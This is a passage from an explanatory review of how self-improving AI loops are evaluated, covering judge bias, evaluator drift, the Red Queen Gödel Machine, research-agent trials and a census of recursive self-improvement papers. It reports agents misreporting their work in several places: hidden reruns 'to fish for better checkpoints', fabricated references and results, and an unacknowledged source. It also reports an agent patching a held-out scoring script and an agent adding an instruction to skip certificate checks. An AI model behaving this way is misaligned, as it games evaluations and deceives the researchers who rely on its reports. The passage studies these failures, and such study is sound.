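Answering first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the gap between the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge's pass rate and the real pass rate from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. Programs also have no single final answer to match, so the simple limit on false positives does not apply to code, and it would not apply to research reports or website designs either. Zhou suggests having a judge commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests before reading such work, but has not tried it.

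The experiments were also limited to models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the main result used grade-school maths with written reasoning suppressed. The gap was much smaller when the proposer could reason in writing. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge's estimate of its accuracy was slightly too low. But even an able model can face the risk when an improvement loop gives it problems near the limit of its ability.

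### Is a judge from another model family better?

Good evidence suggests that using a separate evaluator usually helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from models in the same family, and solutions from other families. Checks across families were often the most useful, especially compared with self-checking. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and training a model to reason could strengthen this tendency.

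As models got stronger, they became less useful for checking themselves and more useful for checking others, so the advantage of using another family grew. This can be true even though Kim and Goel found that stronger models make more similar mistakes, because a strong judge from another family makes fewer mistakes in total, even if a larger share of them match the proposer's.

SynthAVE gives a rough idea of how much it helps to use judges from different families. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The two judges at the start of this section each accept 10% of bad candidates. If these correlations applied to them, both would accept the same bad candidate 5.8% of the time if they came from the same family and 4.1% if they came from different families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Switching families would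 remove about a third of the excess over 1%.

Zhou's results show that replacing the judge with a different model does not always help. The trained answers came from a Qwen model. Llama accepted far fewer of the wrong answers than the original Qwen judge did, but Gemma accepted slightly more. Neither replacement helped as much as having the Qwen judge answer the question first.

The most direct way to choose a validator is to collect bad candidates that the evaluator has accepted and count how many the validator also accepts. These candidates should come from late in a search, after the proposer has adapted to the evaluator. Zhou's panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers among the earlier ones, so testing it only on those would have made it look safer than it was after training. An executable test or expert review also has to confirm independently that the candidates are bad, because a third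 model judge could make the same error as the other two.

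## What happens when the evaluator is changed along with the system?

Even a well-chosen evaluator stops being useful once nearly every candidate passes. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which one agent wrote research papers and another reviewed them. When they kept the same reviewer throughout, it eventually accepted all 75 of the papers used to score the writer, so its decisions no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones. A fixed test also gives the search more rounds to find gaps in the test, and it can miss kinds of behaviour that did not exist when it was designed.

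Some designers therefore let the evaluator change during the loop. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call any change to the evaluator or to the definition of success a criterion change. After such a change, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that a higher score may then reflect a change in what the loop measures.

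Gong and colleagues use the term evaluator drift for changes in the criteria used to judge updates. A fixed judge with a bias can also distort selection, but its bias stays the same. Drift can reinforce itself if the loop revises the judge using outputs that earlier judges selected, because mistakes they accepted may then serve as examples of good work.

### Separating a better system from an easier judge

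Suppose an agent rewrites the sorting library's documentation, and a model judge passes or fails each of its 100 pages (the numbers are invented). In round 1, judge A passes 60 pages. By round 10, the loop has new documentation and a revised judge B, which passes 74. To find out where the 14 extra passes came from, the team runs both judges on both versions:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Effect of changing the judge |
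|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 documentation | 60 | 71 | +11 |
| Round 10 documentation | 63 | 74 | +11 |
| Effect of changing the documentation | +3 | +3 | |

The reported rise splits into two parts:

74 − 60 = (63 − 60) + (74 − 63) = 3 + 11.

Only 3 of the 14 passes came from the new documentation. Changing the judge can also hide an improvement. If judge B were stricter and passed 45 of the old pages and 50 of the new ones, the loop's chart would fall from 60 to 50 even though both judges scored the new version higher. Rescoring takes little work if the loop has stored its old outputs, because only the judges have to run again.

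The result is harder to interpret when the judges disagree. Suppose judge A passes 60 pages of each version, while judge B passes 62 of the old pages and 74 of the new. Judge B may be detecting an improvement that judge A misses, or the agent may have learned to pass judge B without improving the pages. The four scores fit both explanations, so the team needs another measurement, such as expert ratings of a sample of pages. Even when the judges agree, they may share a bias.

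For this reason, Chen, Zhu and Zheng require every retained version to have a score on the same fixed audit set before they accept a claim that gains accumulate.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judges

The system is named after biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors adapt too. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of versions that edit their own code. Each version contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge their work, and a meta-agent that edits both. The meta-agent cannot edit the code that runs the search and records the scores.

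Iacob and colleagues divide the search into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every task agent, so the agents' scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search generates new evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with trusted labels. For paper reviewers, the labels are conference decisions to accept or reject. For proof graders, they are human grades of Olympiad solutions. For code reviewers, they record whether people accepted a change or whether a patch passed its tests.

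At the end of an epoch, a new evaluator replaces the current one only if it has a strictly higher anchor score. The score is a cautious estimate of accuracy. For an evaluator with S correct and F wrong verdicts, it is the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

which describes the plausible values of the true accuracy. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 cases scores about 0.53, while one that is right on 70 of 100 scores about 0.62. A short run of lucky verdicts is therefore unlikely to win.

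After the evaluator is replaced, the system deletes every score that the old evaluator influenced and keeps the results of executable tests. It rescores an old version only when the search returns to it. The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, which keeps the total number of rescored records below twice the search budget. In a comparison run without deletion, the ranking of versions hardly changed after a replacement, and replacements eventually stopped.

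Let Q(e) be the accuracy of evaluator e on the anchor. If every estimate is within η of the true value and the evaluator with the highest estimate wins, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η,

because the estimate for the new evaluator can be too high by η and the estimate for the old one too low by η. This limits how much worse the judge can become on the anchor, but it says nothing about cases unlike those in the anchor. The loop also consults the same cases at every checkpoint, so the winner's curse applies to evaluators as well. Iacob and colleagues keep separate test data for their final comparisons.

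### Did changing the evaluator help?

The main comparison is with a similar search that keeps its evaluator fixed:

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | Held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, programming in several languages | Held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers | Mean acceptance by four model reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
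| Writing proofs | Mean grade out of 7 from three model graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding gains are small in absolute terms, at two tasks on DeepSWE (23 against 21 out of 28 held-out tasks) and three on Polyglot (119 against 116 out of 166). Each figure comes from a single search.

It is also doubtful that better reviews produced the DeepSWE gain. The loop replaced its code reviewer three times before it wrote the winning coder, and the reviewer's anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22. Yet every reviewer except the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed their tests. The gain may be a side effect of evolving the coder and reviewer together, since 83% of the accepted code changes edited both or affected code they shared.

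The last reviewer, which took over after the winning coder had been created, had an anchor score of 0.48. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches but only 47% of the correct ones. The earlier reviewer had accepted 85% and 89%, respectively.

In paper writing, Iacob and colleagues found that the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Their own system therefore collected AI papers accepted by a reviewer that was later replaced, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI papers and 32% of human ones. It agreed with conference decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the fixed-evaluator reviewer. The similar acceptance rates do not show that it judges AI papers correctly, because it was rewarded for rejecting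 any of the collected papers and no person checked whether they deserved rejection.

The writer's advantage does not depend on that reviewer. The other three reviewers accepted an average of 43.7% of the Red Queen writer's papers and 25.7% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator search.

The proof results depend more on which graders are used. Three model graders marked each system's solutions to 20 Olympiad problems. The Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for IMO25, a human-engineered system. But one grader had evolved alongside the prover. When Iacob and colleagues excluded that grader's marks, the prover scored 4.03 and IMO25 scored 4.08. The prover's score was still higher than the 3.60 from the fixed-evaluator search, but the standard errors of the three-grader averages are about 0.4, so the evidence for that gain is weak too.

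The averages imply that the prover's own grader gave it about 4.9 and gave IMO25 just over 4. That grader awarded full marks to 60% of the prover's solutions, compared with 40% and 45% from the other two graders. As with judge B in the documentation example, there are two plausible explanations. The prover's grader may have correctly given high marks to good proofs that the others marked down. It had agreed with human graders more often than rival graders on a separate set of proofs, and the search had led it to credit proofs that were correct but terse. Alternatively, the prover may have learned to write proofs that this grader overrates. Human grades for the new proofs could distinguish between these explanations, but Iacob and colleagues used only automated graders.

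The experiment with the most repeated runs changed the tasks instead of the judge. Agents wrote reward functions, which are scoring rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. One search scored the agents on plain walking throughout, and another gradually added obstacles. Iacob and colleagues ran each search five times and tested the winning agents on a fixed jumping task. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without. Because the final task was fixed, this gain is easier to interpret than the proof grades.

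### An editable improver with a fixed evaluation

A loop can change how it produces improvements without changing how it measures them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine by putting the agent that does the tasks and the meta agent that writes modifications into one editable program. The meta agent can rewrite itself, including how it plans changes and remembers earlier results.

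In the main experiments, the system cannot change how the loop selects parents or evaluates agents. The set of tasks and the underlying language models also stay fixed. The agents cannot access the test tasks, which are used only for the final evaluation. According to Zhang and colleagues, keeping selection and evaluation fixed makes experiments more stable and safer, but limits how much of itself the system can improve. They also report preliminary experiments in which the system could edit its parent-selection rule.

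The fixed evaluation let the researchers isolate what the meta agents had learned. They took meta agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, froze them, and had them write new agents for grading Olympiad proofs. Within 50 attempts, test accuracy rose from 0 to a median of 0.62. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero in the same number of attempts. Part of the rise came from learning the required output format, which the starting agent got wrong every time, but none of it could have come from an easier test.

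A system can still learn something harmful from fixed tasks. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some benchmark tasks for Hyperagents used self-signed security certificates. The meta agent then added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary held-out tasks, even after the loop had switched to a clean benchmark. A team that repairs its evaluator should therefore retest the versions that the faulty one accepted.

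### When one model is both solver and judge

Training can change the evaluator even when nobody intends it to. *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to fill four roles. A challenger writes problems, a planner outlines a solution, a solver answers, and a critic scores the problems and plans. The roles share their weights, so an update that improves the solver also changes the critic.

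A new problem needs a critic's score of at least 0.7 out of 1 to enter the training data. The challenger's reward for such a problem gives equal weight to this score, to correct formatting and to difficulty, which is the share of the solver's attempts that fail. The solver's reward is

0.2 × plan score + 0.6 × correctness + 0.2 × format.

A program outside the model checks whether the answer is correct by comparing it with a stored solution or by running tests. This limits how much an inaccurate critic can harm the solver.

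The critic's reward depends only on format, so it does not directly encourage accurate scoring. The external check is also unreliable, because the challenger supplies the solution or tests for each new problem. Peng and colleagues check that generated tests can run, but a test that runs can still be wrong. If the stored answer is wrong, correct solutions fail, the problem appears difficult and the challenger's reward rises.

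The solver's success rate during training is not a reliable measure of progress either, because the challenger is meant to make the problems harder. Peng and colleagues instead measured progress on nine public benchmarks with fixed answers or tests. The average score rose from 47.6% to 50.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 55.7% to 55.9% for Qwen3-4B.

### Does a fixed reference need the last word?

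Iacob and colleagues argue that AI systems will need evolving evaluation to go beyond what fixed tests can measure. The saturated paper reviewer is evidence for this, as is Kim and colleagues' finding that judges underrate models stronger than themselves. The opposing argument is that a judge that changes with the system cannot by itself show that the system has improved. The proof results support this argument, because the lead over IMO25 disappeared without the prover's own grader.

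A two-layer arrangement can address both concerns. The inner evaluator guides the search and changes along the way, while a fixed reference outside the loop determines which evaluator replaces it. Separate held-out tasks measure the final system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine follows this arrangement most closely in coding, where executable tests can check both the reviewer and the coder.

The arrangement works less well when there is a reference for checking the judge but none for checking the work it judges. The system can compare paper reviewers across epochs because they are all checked against the same conference decisions. It has no such reference for the papers its own agents write, so it can identify the best writer only within an epoch. Iacob and colleagues had to use a panel of model reviewers afterwards to compare writers across epochs.

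The reference can also become outdated or be wrong from the start. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits them to distinctions it already contains. For example, human-written papers may not show how a reviewer handles faults that are common only in AI-written ones. A team can add new cases to the anchor, but it should then score the current evaluators on both the old and new sets to keep the record comparable.

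Without a trusted reference, the loop cannot distinguish a more accurate new judge from one that is merely more favourable to the current system. The team can put all the scores on one scale by freezing an early judge and using it to score every later version. But the later versions may differ greatly from the work on which the team first checked that judge, and the team cannot tell from its scores whether it still judges them correctly.

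## Who can validate research that no program can check?

No program can show that a research paper is worth publishing in the way that a timing program can show that a sorting patch is faster. Whether an idea is new depends on everything other people have published, and whether an experiment was a good choice depends on what else the researchers could have run. A conclusion can also go beyond the evidence even when every number in the paper is correct. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers avoided most of these problems because they had a measurable target.

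Loops that write papers therefore tend to rely on a model reviewer, which often serves as both evaluator and validator. Its criticisms of each draft shape the next one, and its verdict on the last draft is often the only evidence that the paper is good.

Human peer review, the obvious alternative, is inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two trials, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

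The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024, was an early system to run the whole loop of ideas, experiments, writing and automated review. In 2025, its developers submitted three papers generated by its successor for double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop's reviewers served as a validator outside the system's own loop. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that an acceptance is weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research, because a developer can easily generate and submit many papers and report only the successes.

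### Two unpublished questions, graded by their authors

Kirgis and colleagues wanted validators who knew the subject better than a typical conference reviewer. They gave an agent the central question of a NeurIPS 2026 submission that was not yet public. The submission's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference paper. In this design, called a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

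The study used two such papers. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. The other was about a detector that, without access to the correct answers, raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question using OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents. It had six days, $3,000 in credits for model calls, and separate credits for graphics processors. The researchers added the sixth day because both agents had submitted lists of what they would do with more time, along with drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject".

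The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. The authors of the original papers rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
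| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The reviewers liked the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Their main objections were that the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original detector paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

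### The right objections, given the wrong weight

Each agent had access to four automated reviewers. One was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The other three were outside tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. All four were evaluators because the agent used their comments to revise the paper.

The subagent accepted no draft in about fifteen rounds, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms. An expert objected that the five main traits in the personality paper looked hand-picked. The subagent had already made the same point, adding that the choice gave the method the easiest possible test. On the detector paper, the subagent warned that failing to find an advantage with six hand-designed statistics did not prove that none existed. Nguyen raised the same objection.

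But the subagent listed these problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, though they also ran some of the experiments that reviewers asked for. The personality agent compared its method with a rival given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. But neither agent started again with a new approach. The detector agent had rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and spent the remaining days on a paper about their failure. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

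When the reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most favourable one. The Stanford tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, while the other tools and the subagent were much more critical. Both agents cited the Stanford verdict in their final reports.

Selection failed as much as evaluation did. The writer decided which reviews to believe and which direction to keep, whereas a fixed rule requiring every reviewer to accept would have rejected every draft. The loop also had no earlier accepted version to return to after a rejection. Rejecting a sorting patch leaves the old library in place, but here each rejected draft became the starting point for the next. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design required the agents to produce a paper, with no option to abstain, which may have pushed the detector agent towards a negative result.

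A separate selector could have stopped the bad papers but would not have produced good ones. It is also unclear how far the selector could trust the automated reviewers. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record as the subagent. The subagent was too lenient, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

Kirgis and colleagues reran the detector question with a different model and different agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The agent did little better and failed in many of the same ways. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

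Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The core research team has also said publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, team members say this view could have influenced the study, and that they want researchers who disagree with them to join future studies.

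### Reviewing the paper or the work behind it

The subagent in the shadow evaluations saw only the finished paper. ResearchArena, described in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. Three coding agents wrote papers on 13 computer-science topics, with three attempts at each topic, producing 117 papers in total. The agents were Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and Kimi Code running K2.5.

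The Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored only the manuscripts, on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, compared with 5.59 for 100 human-written papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 5.34 for 100 that it rejected. On this evidence, Claude Code's papers were about as good as an ordinary ICLR submission.

That comparison is unreliable because the tool's scores for accepted and rejected papers differ so little. Human reviewers had scored the two groups 1.52 points apart, while the tool scored them 0.25 points apart. Part of the human gap arises because the same human scores help determine which papers ICLR accepts. If the tool's scores follow a normal distribution, the reported means and spreads imply that a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also read each of the tool's reviews and judged whether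 it amounted to an acceptance. By that count, the tool accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected, so it would provide little protection as a validator.

The three agents then reviewed every paper again, this time with read-only access to the code, logs and results. They checked the reported numbers against the saved outputs and looked up the references online. Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points, Kimi Code's by 0.86 and Codex's by 0.42, which reduced Claude Code's lead over Codex from 0.52 points to 0.09. Both the reviewers and the material had changed, so some of the drop may reflect stricter reviewers. Each agent also reviewed its own papers, so self-preference may have raised some scores.

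The human inspection provides clearer evidence. Two of the researchers examined each paper together and recorded problems that anyone could verify from the files:

| Agent | Papers whose results did not match the saved outputs | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code's papers received the highest scores from the reviewer that read only the manuscripts, although nearly a third of them reported results that Claude Code's own files contradicted. Codex's papers misrepresented their results far less often, but many of its experiments were too small to support a conclusion. A reviewer with access to the files can catch a made-up number, but deciding whether an experiment is large enough still takes some judgment. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading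 conference.

A larger experiment also found that reviewers need the code. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week project in which AI agents published 936 studies on the research platform alphaXiv. When evaluation relied on the text alone, the agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in experimental code. Some agents later set up their own journal, whose reviewers ran the code and caught flaws that text-only review had missed. Running the code did not address the studies' main weakness, which was a lack of novelty. The researchers judged that only 20% of the studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers.

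Model reviewers can be useful for checking honesty even when they are less reliable on quality. The news site Inc. Russia reports a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra judged all 135 papers, and about 114 failed its integrity check, mostly for describing work that the systems had not done. Scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. Astra was also one of the nine systems, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. It may have been the most honest system, but the test can't establish that because Astra graded its own papers.

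### A measured gain that was not a discovery

Even when a research project has a numerical target, someone still has to interpret the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, encountered this problem with InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the evaluation gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The evaluation compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

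On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it also slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents had reported better results than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the metrics, while Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye excluded the gains from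 these reruns.

The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had based them on. Here the evaluator returned real training scores, but the proposer chose which runs to make and how to report them. The researchers had to check every submission themselves.

Novelty became even harder to judge with newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but its write-up did not mention SDPO. The researchers found that it had searched the starting code for the name SDPO and concluded that its score came mostly from memory. A reviewer with only the write-up and the score could easily have mistaken the method for an independent discovery.

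Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable cheating in their logs. Their agents started with attractive claims and gave them up when the experiments failed. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. One possible reason for the difference is that InnovationEval gave its agents a number to raise, but the tasks and most of the models also differed.

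### What each validator catches and costs

No single validator covers everything that can go wrong with a paper:

| Validator | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Invented numbers, coding errors that prevent a rerun, lucky runs | A poor question or unsuitable data | As much computing as the original experiment, or more |
| Access to code and logs | Results that differ from the files, hidden reruns, unacknowledged sources | Weak ideas, and anything that the logs did not record | Hours of reading, or model calls |
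| Preregistered tests | Hypotheses, measures or numbers of runs chosen after seeing the results | A badly designed test that the researcher follows faithfully | Planning time and less freedom to change course |
| Expert review | Unoriginal work, poor choice of experiment, conclusions that go too far | Faults in code or data that the expert does not inspect | Days of scarce expert time |

Replication takes two forms. Running the same code on the same data shows whether the reported numbers came from that code. Repeating the experiment with new random starting values or new data tests whether the result was luck, and would be the better check on the InnovationEval reruns. Neither form makes an uninteresting result worth publishing. The agents in the shadow evaluations supplied code for reproducing their results, but the experts still rejected both papers.

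Code and logs can answer questions that a paper leaves open, but someone has to read them. AI as Normal Technology reports that the shadow evaluations took over a hundred hours of log analysis. A model can do this reading with less human effort, as in ResearchArena. The logs also need to come from a program that the proposer can't edit, unlike those in the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment.

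Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the data and the analysis before running the experiment. An agent that had to declare its number of training runs in advance could not have added more without leaving evidence. But a registered test can still be weak. In the rerun of the detector question, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative finding, but its experiments were too small.

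Some researchers are trying to make more of a paper checkable by programs. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes publishing research as a structured package, so that software can verify the objective parts and human reviewers can concentrate on judgment. Each claim in the package comes with the conditions under which it holds and what would disprove it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) adds a test that a computer can run to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. If the detector agent had claimed only that six particular signals failed, a program could have confirmed it. The agent's broader claim, that no internal signal could work, has no such test. A person still has to judge whether a test matches its claim, so the package keeps the claim's original wording next to the test.

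Expert review is the only validator in the table that directly addresses whether the work was worth doing, and it is the hardest to scale. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each one needed specialists and days of their time. An expert who comments on drafts also becomes an evaluator, so a second expert is needed for the final verdict. Less time-consuming checks can reduce the number of papers that experts have to read. In ResearchArena, comparing the reported results with the saved outputs would have removed 77% of Kimi Code's papers before expert review.

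## How often do published systems keep the roles apart, and what do outside checks show?

Most published loops have some check beyond the tasks that guided the search, but far fewer have one that the search never used. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured this in a census of papers on recursive self-improvement, in which a system's accepted changes help it make further improvements. On 17 October 2026, they searched arXiv titles and abstracts for that phrase and close variants. They found 173 records, 106 of them posted since 1 September.

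They kept a study if it ran a loop that proposes and retains changes, described the outcome and claimed an improvement. They excluded surveys, position papers, pure theory and benchmarks with no improving system of their own, but kept studies whose loops failed. Of the 114 remaining studies, 90 describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, and the other 24 mention the idea only as motivation. The main figures cover the 90.

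An AI assistant read the full text of each study and proposed codes for 30 items, each with a pointer to the supporting passage. A control that a paper does not mention counts as absent, so the census may miss controls that researchers used but did not report.

### Which separations do the studies report?

| Reported practice | Studies out of 90 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation beyond the development tasks, including partial or unclear separation | 81 | 90% |
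| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 | 60% |
| Outside checks at several rounds or checkpoints | 39 | 43% |
| Self-judgment or a model judge as all or part of the development signal | 34 | 38% |
| Comparison with a non-recursive method on an equal budget | 33 | 37% |
| Outside checks on at least two reruns of the whole loop | 20 | 22% |
| Acceptance rule that allows for noise | 17 | 19% |
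| Control run with feedback removed or randomised | 17 | 19% |

The 60% figure is the closest measure of how many loops have a true validator. Another 27 studies meet only the looser standard. Of these, 14 also used the evaluation tasks to make a choice, such as which version to report; 5 held out only part of the main result; and 8 did not explain how the tasks related to the loop.

Published systems often don't fully separate the evaluator from the proposer. In 20 studies, the system's own judgment helps guide the search. In 14, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to control the changes.

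Outside graders may not be independent either. Among the 25 studies with at least some open-ended outputs, one used human raters alone for the final check, four used a model judge alone, 15 mixed several kinds of grader, and five had no outside check. The census records the type of grader but can't measure whether the grader shares the evaluator's bias.

The figure for acceptance rules is generous because it includes simple precautions, such as scoring a candidate several times. Without any such rule, a loop can keep accepting changes even when no proposal helps. Rerunning the whole loop would show whether its gains were repeatable, but 66 studies report only one run or omit the number of runs.

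Some studies claim that the proposer itself has improved. Testing this claim requires comparing earlier and later proposers from identical starting systems on equal budgets. If, for example, any proposer could add 0.1 to system A's score and 0.8 to system B's, an early proposer working on A would look much worse than an equally good later one working on B. Only 4 of the 26 studies that make the claim run this comparison. One of them, MetaRSI, found that the original proposer added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

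### How reliable are the counts?

The coding for this review also separated roles, on a small scale. A human coder who had not seen the AI assistant's codes coded a random sample of 30 studies. Their codes differed in 177 of 900 cases. A third reader settled each disagreement from the full text, without knowing which code came from which coder, and had to cite a passage for every decision. This reader upheld the human coder's code in 174 cases and the AI assistant's in 3.

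Chen, Zhu and Zheng later excluded one of the 30 studies because its loop had never run. These are the results for the other 29:

| Item | AI-assisted first pass | After the third reader's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation beyond the development tasks | 93% | 83% |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 66% | 41% |
| At least two audited reruns | 17% | 14% |
| Control run with feedback removed or randomised | 7% | 28% |
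| Claims broader than the tests | 17% | 55% |

The AI assistant credited studies with independent evaluation too readily and missed most of the studies whose claims went beyond their tests. It also missed some control runs, so not all of its mistakes favoured the studies.

Among the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursive self-improvement, the share with evaluation on unused tasks falls from 60% to 45%, and the share with audited reruns falls from 22% to 14%. The first drop probably reflects errors in coding the studies, since the AI assistant credited far more of the sampled studies with evaluation on unused tasks than the third reader's decisions supported. The second is more likely to be chance, because the human coder and the AI assistant agreed about reruns in 97% of cases.

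The researchers clarified the coding rules and recoded the other studies with AI help, but no person checked most of those codes. The 45% is therefore probably closer to the truth than the 60%, although 22 studies are too few for a precise estimate. The third reader examined only disagreements, so any mistake both coders made would remain.

### When the outside check disagreed with the search

In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own experiments include development gains that transferred only partly or not at all. The robotics loop that never completed its fridge task is one of them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng sort the cases by what went wrong:

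- In 11 studies, the development score and the outside check disagreed about the same systems.
- In 5, the gain was smaller outside the search or did not carry over to a different kind of task.
- In 7, gains reversed in later rounds or failed to recur in another run.
- In one, the system tampered with the outside check. An agent evolved by AIDE², a loop that improves research agents, patched a held-out scoring script.

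ECG-RSI, a loop for improving models that read electrocardiograms, made smaller gains on external benchmarks each round. Over three rounds, its error rate on the tasks that supplied feedback fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. Its gains on seven external benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and then 0.38 points, and results on three of them got worse in the last round. In DataFoundry, which evolves programs that prepare training data, a finance score fell from 66.1 to 58.3 when the loop ran one round past its best result.

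These 24 cases do not give a failure rate. Of the 90 main studies, 64 do not report development scores and outside checks in a form that could reveal a disagreement. Of the other 26, 22 report a disagreement, but researchers may be more likely to publish both scores when the difference is interesting. In 6 of the 24 cases, the disagreement concerns a comparison method, a variant or a candidate that the loop did not keep, not the proposed system. On the other hand, in a study of evolving agent skills that the census cites, 9 of 11 skills selected on validation tasks also improved results on the released test.

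### RRSI: a gain that barely left its benchmark

In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) evolved an agent's harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed language model). They ran the search on 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark, then tested the final harness on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three different benchmarks of professional work.

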